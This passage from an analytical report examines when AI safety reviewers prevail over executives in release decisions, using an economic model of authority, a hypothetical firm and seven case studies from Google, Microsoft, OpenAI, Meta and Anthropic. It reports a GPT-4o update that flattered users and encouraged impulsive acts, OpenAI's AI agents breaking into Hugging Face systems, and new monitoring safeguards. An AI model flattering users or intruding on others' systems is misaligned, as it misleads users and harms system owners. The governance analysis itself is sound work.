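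A long management chain stops some warnings on the way up and discourages people from sending others. If four managers each pass on 70 per cent of warnings, the reviewer's chance of success is at most 24 per cent, even if the chief executive acts on every warning that arrives. That is below the 30 per cent she needs to speak up, so she says nothing. With only one such manager, she speaks up if she expects the chief executive to act on more than about 43 per cent of the warnings that arrive, since 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.3.

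Higher rank may reduce the personal harm from objecting. If that harm fell from 3 points to 1, a chance of success above 10 per cent would be enough to justify an objection. But senior people can also have more to lose, and much depends on how well the company protects their pay and jobs. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined people who had reported wrongdoing in various industries. More than 90 per cent were insiders, and about 80 per cent of those were mid-level employees or executives. Reporting harmed career prospects in 43 to 57 per cent of the cases. Objecting to a launch date is probably much less dangerous than reporting wrongdoing, but the cases suggest that middle or high rank alone gives little protection.

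### When can a junior expert prevail over a senior executive?

Despite all this, junior experts do sometimes get their way, and a model from economics helps to explain when. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a matter may overrule her subordinate, but she usually accepts his proposal because she might otherwise choose something worse. The model works as follows:

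- A superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. Neither knows at first what each project is worth, and some would be very harmful.
- Both investigate, which takes effort. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*.
- If the superior learns this, she chooses her own favourite project, which is worth *B* to her.
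- If only the subordinate learns it, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *b* to him, and she accepts. On average it is worth *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more closely their aims agree.
- If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

The superior's expected payoff is therefore *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of her effort. The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. His rank has no direct effect on this probability.

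At Alder, the chief product officer has the formal authority to release Steward. Suppose a junior reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of working out which version is safe enough to sell, while the chief product officer, who has twenty other launches to sign, has only a 10 per cent chance of learning enough to judge Steward independently. The reviewer then has real authority 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. If the chief product officer studies Steward closely and raises that chance to 80 per cent, the reviewer has real authority only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time.

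The model also explains how hard each of them investigates. The superior's marginal benefit from raising *E* is (1 − *αe*)*B*, so she investigates less when her subordinate is well informed and shares her aims. The subordinate's marginal benefit from raising *e* is (1 − *E*)*b*, so he investigates less when he expects her to know enough to overrule him. An applied scientist who hears that the findings will not matter has little reason to look for more.

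A junior expert has more influence when the executive cannot easily check the matter and the two want broadly the same thing. This fits the lawyer whose word could override any number of unhappy executives, because few executives can judge a legal requirement for themselves and hardly any want to break the law. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate gains influence when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent, because the superior then has less time to investigate. Superiors may also gain a reputation for intervening only in matters important to them. That may be why the product team in Ahlawat and colleagues' study kept the feature it wanted to sell and accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

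A senior lead loses her advantage when she has nothing to tell the executive. If the product team restricts testing and her chance of learning the truth falls to 20 per cent, she has real authority at most 20 per cent of the time, even as a vice-president. The executive may also be well informed and still want to launch. Ahlawat and colleagues found that senior leaders at companies with mature procedures appeared to read the review documents in detail and questioned data that looked selectively chosen. Such leaders are harder to mislead, but a lead cannot rely on knowing more than they do to get her way. If she opposes nearly every launch, executives may conclude that her aims are too far from theirs and stop following her advice.

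Release decisions differ from the basic model in two ways that make the governance lead's position worse. The model has one subordinate, but the chief product officer hears about Steward from both the governance lead, who knows about the forged invoices, and the head of product, who knows what customers want. The head of product's aims are probably closer to the chief product officer's, so the chief product officer may follow the head of product when short of time. The default is also different. In the model, two uninformed people do nothing, but at Alder doing nothing means that Steward launches on 1 June as planned.

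Subordinates may also withhold information for reasons unrelated to their careers. Aghion and Tirole show that when a subordinate's aims differ enough from those of a superior who has the right to decide, the subordinate may say less, because the superior could use the information to choose something the subordinate dislikes. Suppose Alder's reviewer knows that a warning on the payment screen would satisfy the regulator. If she mentions it, the chief product officer may choose the warning and leave unattended payment switched on. If she doesn't, she may get the safer product, but the chief product officer decides without knowing all the options. When a superior and subordinate have similar aims, the superior's right to decide can instead encourage the subordinate to share more.

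The remaining option is to give the expert formal authority. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company should organise this work. Several groups recommended a veto that people at many levels could use, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. They wanted a decision to stop development to be final. The proposal came from a self-selected audience interested in responsible AI, and the workshop did not test it in a company.

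In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving a subordinate formal authority gives him more reason to investigate, because nobody can overrule him, but the superior loses control of the decision. A reviewer at Alder with a final veto would probably test Steward more thoroughly, and product managers would have good reason to consult her in February. She could also block Steward's release over a fault that most customers would gladly accept, and the chief executive could not overrule her.

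## When reviewers objected to an AI release, who prevailed?

Reviewers lost most of the AI release disputes that have become public. Companies have also held models back, sometimes at considerable cost, but they have usually presented this as their own decision and rarely said whether anyone inside had to push for it. Seven cases at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are documented well enough to compare. They differ in the objector's rank, the objector's power over the release, and whether a rule, an executive or outside pressure decided the outcome.

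### Google's Bard: a lead edits her reviewers' objection

In March 2023 two reviewers at Google recommended blocking the release of Bard, the company's competitor to OpenAI's ChatGPT. They thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready, even with its safeguards. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the risks, according to two people cited in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

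Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group charged with upholding Google's AI principles, gave a different account. She told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers had no role in judging whether to proceed. She also said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the analysis and added further risks to it. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), she said she had escalated the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

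On either account, the reviewers could not stop Bard. If Gennai is right, they could only list its risks, not advise on whether to launch it. Senior leaders may then have read a longer list of risks without learning that two reviewers wanted Google to hold Bard back. A lead at Alder would do the same by forwarding the test results on forged invoices but deleting the request to switch off unattended payment.

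Promoting Gennai would not have helped the two reviewers, because she was the one who removed their recommendation. They needed a way to reach the senior leaders without going through her, such as a right to attach a dissent that she could not edit.

Executives well above Gennai had already settled much of the question. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, decided in December 2022 to prepare a range of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of Google's products. In a recording that the newspaper reviewed, Gennai, who attended the council's meeting, told her staff that Walker had called the products "the company priority" and asked the executives to get in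 line. Some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards. Although they were senior and had a formal role in reviewing products, they too were under pressure from the chief executive.

Gennai herself relaxed one of the standards that month. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Child safety still required a full score, but she told her group that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough to launch when it came to fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, according to Bloomberg. A lower standard gives reviewers fewer grounds to object to a release.

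Objections from the wider staff had no visible effect on the launch either. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed with its author about the quality of Bard's answers. One tester found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash.

Google said that it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the release had been conservative, "with significant caution and limits" (*Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard*, 2023). If that account is right, the reviewers prevailed only in part, because they had asked Google to block the release and it restricted it instead.

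In 2020 Google judged Meena, an earlier chatbot similar to Bard, too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. Google's reviewers may have been no more senior then than in 2023. The clearest difference is that by 2023 a competitor had a chatbot with an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google had little to lose by delaying Meena, but in 2023 executives thought delay might lose them the search business, and they released Bard despite similar concerns.

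### The GPT-4 test that skipped its review

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft later told the UK government that the two companies had defined capability levels at which a model had to go to the board before its first release. But in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, described the test to Roose (2024) of the New York Times. Kokotajlo had heard that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that the board then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that a small trial had mixed in results from an early GPT-4. Microsoft said the board had not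 reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

The board's rank was hardly the problem. Two large companies had created it jointly and given it a right that most reviewers lack, to approve models before release. But that right is useless if a team can launch without asking. Alder's junior security reviewer is better placed in this respect because the release software requires the reviewer's approval, whereas evidently no such requirement stopped the trial in India.

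Microsoft's staff may have defied the board unintentionally, either because they thought a small trial did not count as a release or because they did not know which model they were testing. The company's mistaken denial two years later makes the second explanation more plausible, since its spokesman said it had taken "more research" to discover that the trial had used the model.

The test seems to have done little direct harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman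 over Elon Musk* (2026). But Musk's main complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict is weak evidence about the safety review.

TechCrunch reported that the incident was one of the red flags that led the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The directors had the highest formal authority in the company, but Altman returned in less than a week and a new board replaced most of them. A safety lead who reported to the board would have had access to people who could remove the chief executive, but in this case they could not make the removal last.

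Microsoft's ethics specialists did not stop the release of its chatbot, although they had more contact with the product. About ten months before the Bard dispute, they and other employees warned in writing that the technology behind the planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to The New York Times. Microsoft moved most members of one ethics team to other groups in October 2022. The few who remained joined the Bing team's daily meetings, and Microsoft released the chatbot in February 2023. The ethics team then wrote that it still had concerns, including that people might believe the chatbot was human. Microsoft laid the team off in mid-March.

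Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. Microsoft had also limited the initial release and linked the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate. The ethics team had early warning and attended the product team's meetings, advantages that many reviewers lack. But another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later. If executives believed that, better access for the ethics team would have made little difference.

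### GPT-4o: favourable data outweigh the testers' unease

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. Most of the company's automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good. It had also run safety evaluations, which could block a launch but focused on malicious users. In an A/B test comparing the update with the old version, a small group of real users seemed to like the update. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand objected that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

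OpenAI went ahead with the launch because signals from users were favourable, despite the concerns of its expert testers. It later called this "the wrong call". The testers were experienced model designers, but they had only an advisory role in the decision. They had also not identified the fault precisely. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

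The user data were weaker evidence than they looked, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. Suppose, for illustration, that before the A/B test there is a 20 per cent chance that an update is sycophantic, and that a sycophantic update gets a good result 90 per cent of the time and a sound one 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such updates, 18 would be sycophantic with a good result (20 × 0.9) and 48 would be sound with a good result (80 × 0.6). A good result would therefore raise the chance of sycophancy from 20 to 27 per cent (18 out of 66), which would support the experts' unease even though the result seemed to be a reason to dismiss it.

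Training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been restraining sycophancy. Users' approval later helped hide the fault as well.

It is unclear whether a more senior tester would have prevailed. A vice-president who had only a feeling that the model was off might also have been overruled if the data looked favourable. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch, without naming who made the decision or any executive who sided with the testers. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said afterwards that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*.

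OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This gives testers' objections more weight without making the testers more senior. However, somebody still has to decide when a tester's concern is serious enough to block a launch, and that person could again choose to go ahead.

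Product teams could also cite the episode as an argument for launching despite doubts. OpenAI noticed the fault within days of real use and took about 24 hours to complete the withdrawal, so the mistake was fairly easy to reverse. But some people had been relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in the meantime, and OpenAI acknowledged that the fault raised mental health concerns. The argument is weaker still for a model whose first misuse could cause lasting damage.

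### Meta: senior staff on both sides

A senior ethicist does not always object. In August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters on a Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

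Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies. The internal approval process had left those passages in, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that Meta had revised the rules only after Reuters made them public. Horwitz reported no internal objection to the rules. The chief ethicist may have considered the passages and accepted them, or may have approved a very long document without noticing them. In either case, approval from someone of that rank can do harm, because junior colleagues can reasonably assume that an expert has checked the difficult parts.

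Other senior staff at Meta did object to related features. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic chatbots with under-age personas for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block these chatbots because such a product "sexualizes minors".

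According to the documents, safety staff also warned that chatbot companions were capable of sexual interactions, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to them. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that would turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had resisted. Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected those controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

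Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* reports that New Mexico alleged in a filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations. Meta says the state chose documents to give a misleading picture. As a plaintiff, the state does have reason to quote the worst messages and leave out any cases where safety staff won.

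If the allegation is broadly right, this is the clearest public case of fairly senior objectors losing. Sinha and Davis led their functions. High rank can bring an objection to the chief executive's attention, but it does not help much if the chief executive disagrees with it. An appeal to the board would also have been a weak remedy at Meta, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

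### OpenAI halts some of its work on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced it was pausing some internal work on Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities first published in December 2023, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

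OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company had concluded the night before, from internal evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out this level of capability. It therefore paused any activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Some reports were more definite. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had determined that Astra did present a Critical risk, the point at which the framework committed it to pause development. If OpenAI's more cautious wording is accurate, it may have paused slightly before the framework required it to.

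The rule was not the only possible cause. OpenAI's AI agents had recently broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes enough of the sequence to separate some of the causes:

- **After the Hugging Face incident:** OpenAI immediately paused the running of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored the work piece by piece. The incident alone explains this pause.
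- **On 7 August:** After reaching its conclusion about Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. The threshold explains this step.
- **By 18 August:** OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI attributes this slowdown to both developments, along with rapid progress in its research.

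OpenAI's representatives also differed in emphasis. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. Mia Glaese, its head of research, said that everything it was doing was meant to prevent a repeat of the incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. The company also faced outside pressure. Security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had alarmed the public, and American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

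Even if the threshold was only part of the explanation, it changed what the reviewers had to prove. Before the GPT-4o update launched, testers needed a convincing case that something was wrong, and the update went ahead because they had only a suspicion. Astra faced restrictions because its evaluators could not show that it fell below the threshold, and they did not have to prove that it was dangerous. Reviewers need less seniority to prevail when doubt counts in favour of caution.

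Such a rule, read strictly, could delay harmless models until someone can prove them harmless, and OpenAI writes that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Rank may also still matter earlier, when somebody chooses the evaluations and judges whether the results leave room for doubt. An executive who wanted to avoid a pause could press for a more confident reading of the same evidence.

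OpenAI also gave staff a new right to interrupt training and testing, though not releases. If automated monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Whoever is on duty can pause it without an executive's approval. OpenAI's description does not cover what happens if the teams disagree.

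No account of the August pause or of a later cancellation names an employee who asked for the decision and had to overcome resistance. The News International reported in October that OpenAI had cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found in testing, but did not identify who found them or who made the decision. In either case, a reviewer may have persuaded reluctant executives, or the executives may have agreed at once.

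### Restraint at Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic has restricted models when its own rules did not require it. In April 2026 it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations that would use it for defence. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy was not the reason. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wider pause, which the policy permits even when no commitment requires one.

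The judgement of very senior people therefore probably mattered more at Anthropic than a threshold did. This fits a company where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the main decisions about risk. But the case is weak evidence about how objections fare. When the chief executive favours restraint, the AI governance lead doesn't have to win him over, and an announcement from the top doesn't show whether a subordinate had persuaded him. The security incidents and lawmakers' interest also gave Anthropic outside reasons for caution.

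Microsoft requires staff to report proposed "sensitive uses" of AI for review, so these cases reach reviewers before anyone needs to object. Sensitive uses are those that could seriously affect a person's rights or opportunities, cause injury or threaten human rights. In the best-known refusal of this kind, Microsoft declined to supply facial recognition to a California law enforcement agency for officers' cars and body cameras. Brad Smith, the company's president, said in April 2019 that the system would have led police to question too many innocent women and members of minorities, because it had been trained mostly on pictures of white men.

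Microsoft lost one sale through that refusal, but delaying the Bing chatbot would have disrupted a plan that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pressed on every product team. Five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow the policies of its Office of Responsible AI during that period. A company can follow its review procedure much more faithfully with a single customer than with its most important product, so a record of refused sales is a poor guide to what would happen at a major launch.

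### The seven cases compared

The table gives the most likely decisive factor in each case. Several of these judgements are uncertain, especially where a company has described its own decision.

| Case | Who objected | Decision right | Who decided | Outcome | Probably decisive | How the facts emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers under a director | To list risks; their right to advise on launch is disputed | Senior product, research and business leaders | Limited launch instead of a block | Chief executive's response to ChatGPT | Leaks to newspapers |
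| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | Nobody beforehand; the test bypassed a joint safety board | To approve | Microsoft | Test went ahead; board approved it later | Nothing prevented an unapproved test | Former employee; later, court testimony |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers | To advise | Unnamed staff at OpenAI | Launch, then withdrawal | Favourable user data, then public use | OpenAI's own account |
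| Meta's chatbots, 2024–25 | Heads of child safety policy and global safety, on related features; chief ethicist approved the rules | To advise; to approve the rules | Zuckerberg, on minors' access and parental controls | Access approved, controls rejected; rules later revised | Chief executive; for the rules, the press | Leaked document and a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | No named objector | A threshold brought in restrictions | OpenAI; no individual named | Partial halt and delayed training | A rule and a security incident | OpenAI's announcements |
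| Anthropic's models, 2026 | No named objector | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer share decisions | Senior leadership | Restricted access; later, a pause in general release | Senior judgement | Anthropic's announcements |
| Microsoft's facial recognition, by 2019 | No named objector | Review of sensitive uses | Microsoft's leadership | Refused sale | Concern about misidentification, at a low cost | Its president's public remarks |

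The objectors who lost ranged from testers without a public title to the heads of Meta's safety functions. This is some evidence that promotion alone would not solve the problem. But the table cannot show how much rank helps, because the cases of restraint have no named objectors to compare with those who lost.

The cases also differ in many other ways. The GPT-4o update and Astra came from the same company 16 months apart, but Astra involved a written threshold, a recent security incident and a danger that would be much harder to reverse. Meena and Bard also came from the same company, but ChatGPT was released between them. A better comparison would follow similar objections to similar products at one company before and after it promoted its AI governance lead, but none of the seven cases comes close to that.

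### Which disputes become public

People who lose an argument have more reason to resign or talk to a journalist than those who win it. The New York Times's reporting on Bard relied on 15 current and former employees, and Bloomberg's relied on 18. Many of them were unhappy with the company's direction.

Legal agreements also limit which objections become public. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and told Roose he was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back such shares and would release former employees from the promise. While the agreements were in force, the public was more likely to hear from people with unusually strong convictions than from those with milder doubts or greater need of the money.

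Companies have the opposite incentive, because announcing that a model is too powerful to release can make them look responsible and their technology look impressive. Such announcements can be sincere, and OpenAI evidently lost time by pausing. But a company will seldom publicise a pause that resulted from carelessness, or admit that its chief executive resisted the pause for a month. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is a partial exception because the company admitted a mistake, but by then millions of people had been able to see it.

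These filters could hide a large effect of rank. Suppose senior reviewers as a group make 500 objections and win 60 per cent of them, while junior reviewers make 500 and win 20 per cent. A senior person's defeat is more newsworthy, so suppose 20 per cent of senior defeats become public, compared with 5 per cent of junior defeats. Suppose also that companies reveal 2 per cent of the victories in both groups.

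| | Senior reviewers | Junior reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Victories | 300 | 100 |
| Defeats | 200 | 400 |
| Victories that become public | 6 | 2 |
| Defeats that become public | 40 | 20 |
| True success rate | 60% | 20% |
| Success rate in public cases | 13% | 9% |

Under these assumptions, senior reviewers win three times as often as junior reviewers, but someone who read only the news would conclude that both groups nearly always lose and that seniority makes almost no difference. Under different assumptions, news coverage could exaggerate the effect of rank, for example if companies publicised the victories of their most senior safety staff but never those of junior reviewers.

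Court documents avoid some of these problems because a company may have to hand over messages that nobody chose to leak. They helped to reveal the objections at Meta and added detail about the test in India. But lawyers decide which messages to quote, and lawsuits tend to follow products that have caused harm or controversy, so court documents are unlikely to mention a reviewer whose objection prevented harm.

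## Should safety staff report to research leaders or separately?

OpenAI is the main case for comparing embedded and independent safety teams because it has repeatedly opened, moved and closed such teams since 2023. The comparison is rough because the company often changed its safety leaders, teams and launch plans within a few weeks of each other.

### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to early 2026

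| Team | Its work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Began July 2023; ended May 2024, when other research teams took over its work |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks | Ended October 2024; its staff moved elsewhere |
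| Mission Alignment | Keeping OpenAI's work in line with its stated mission | Began September 2024; ended February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons | Began October 2023; OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether it survived July 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Came under a vice-president of research and safety in July 2026 |

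Only Preparedness and Safety Systems routinely assessed models before launch. Critics called the end of the other three teams a retreat from safety, but it is weaker evidence about who prevails in a release decision.

Superalignment was an embedded research team with a very senior leader. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, ran it with Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In the same series of posts, he said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted the company to spend far more of its effort on security, monitoring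 and preparedness.

Leike complained about priorities and resources, not about whom he reported to. His experience still counts against the idea that a safety team gets what it needs by being part of research. But Sutskever may have had less influence by then than his title suggested, because he had voted six months earlier to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman had returned.

OpenAI had launched GPT-4o that same week. The Washington Post later reported that the company squeezed the model's preparedness tests into about a week to meet a launch date set by its leaders, and that it invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. If the Post was right, moving the testers out of research would have done little by itself, because they needed someone who could delay the launch. A safety head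 who reported to the chief executive would have had to appeal to one of the leaders who wanted to keep the date.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team was closer to a group of in-house advisers. The newsletter Obsolete reported that it closed when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that its economic researchers moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and listed Brundage among the people who had run into trouble over research they wanted to publish. Advisers who are separate from product teams can speak more freely, but a company can close such a group without disrupting its launches.

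By then many safety researchers had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who described the GPT-4 test in India, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who worked mainly on AGI safety and preparedness. A spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo's account concerns the influence of both research teams and teams that reviewed models.

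In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI's head of preparedness had stepped down and that the company's Safety Advisory Group had been working under Sandhini Agarwal for two months. A spokesperson said Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgements about which safeguards were necessary. This gave one person a clear view across the different risks. But a reviewer's independence is of little use to colleagues who do not know that she exists or what she is supposed to check, and a former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that staff could not tell what OpenAI had promised or who was doing it.

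In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, reassigned its members and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). That month it also appointed Dylan Scandinaro head of preparedness, the post it had advertised in December. OpenAI had lost a team, but the appointment may have strengthened its release reviews.

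Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director who chairs the board's safety committee, gave a more reassuring account during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said about 200 people worked on safety and other teams had taken over some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The headcount helps show whether the work continued, but not whether those 200 people could delay a launch.

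### Safety and research merge in July 2026

Johannes Heidecke, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and had led its safety systems teams since 2024, told staff in the second week of July 2026 that he was leaving. In a memo obtained by Zeff of Wired, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who was already vice-president of research and head of alignment (making models behave as people intend), became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese.

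Heidecke's post seems to have survived under Glaese, although some early coverage suggested it was gone. Stan reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor, and by August the company was calling Jain "our head of safety". Stan also wrote that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. If so, Heidecke may already have been reporting to research before July. The merger would then have mainly added a manager between the head of safety and the chief research officer, rather than moving an independent function into research.

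Chen explained the change in the memo by writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that shorter release cycles had made it harder than ever to coordinate safety work. In a statement to Zeff, Chen said safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

A faster release cadence favours embedding safety staff because a fixed review period takes up more of a shorter cycle. Suppose a separate team needs ten working days to review a finished model. That is about 17 per cent of a 12-week cycle (60 working days) and half of a four-week cycle (20 working days). A research leader would tolerate the first delay but find the second very hard to accept. If safety staff join at the start and test the model as it develops, perhaps only two or three days of review remain at the end.

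The calculation is based on a fixed four-week cycle, however. A safety head outside research might argue that a model needing ten days of review should not be on a four-week schedule. A safety head who reports to the vice-president responsible for that schedule is less likely to make this argument, and probably less likely to succeed if she does.

It is also unclear whether the earlier arrangement slowed launches much. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the week Heidecke's departure became public and, according to Zeff, said that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with its predecessors. The public accounts of Heidecke's exit do not report that he objected to that launch or resigned over the merger, so his departure is not evidence that he lost a dispute.

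### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but the two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest.

| Question | Financial Times report | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
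| Who assesses the risks? | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate people for areas such as biology and cybersecurity | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement |
| Who brings the work together? | No single team | Jain, to whom all these leaders report |

The accounts agree on the middle row, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* after adding OpenAI's denial to the article. Nobody appears to have lost a job when the work moved. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), a corrected version of an earlier story, Engadget said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team, a post he had held for about six months.

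The Financial Times reported that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended it on safety grounds. He said the company's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Both reasons could be true, since the same change can save money and improve coordination. An unnamed source quoted in the same report described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that OpenAI was not concentrating enough.

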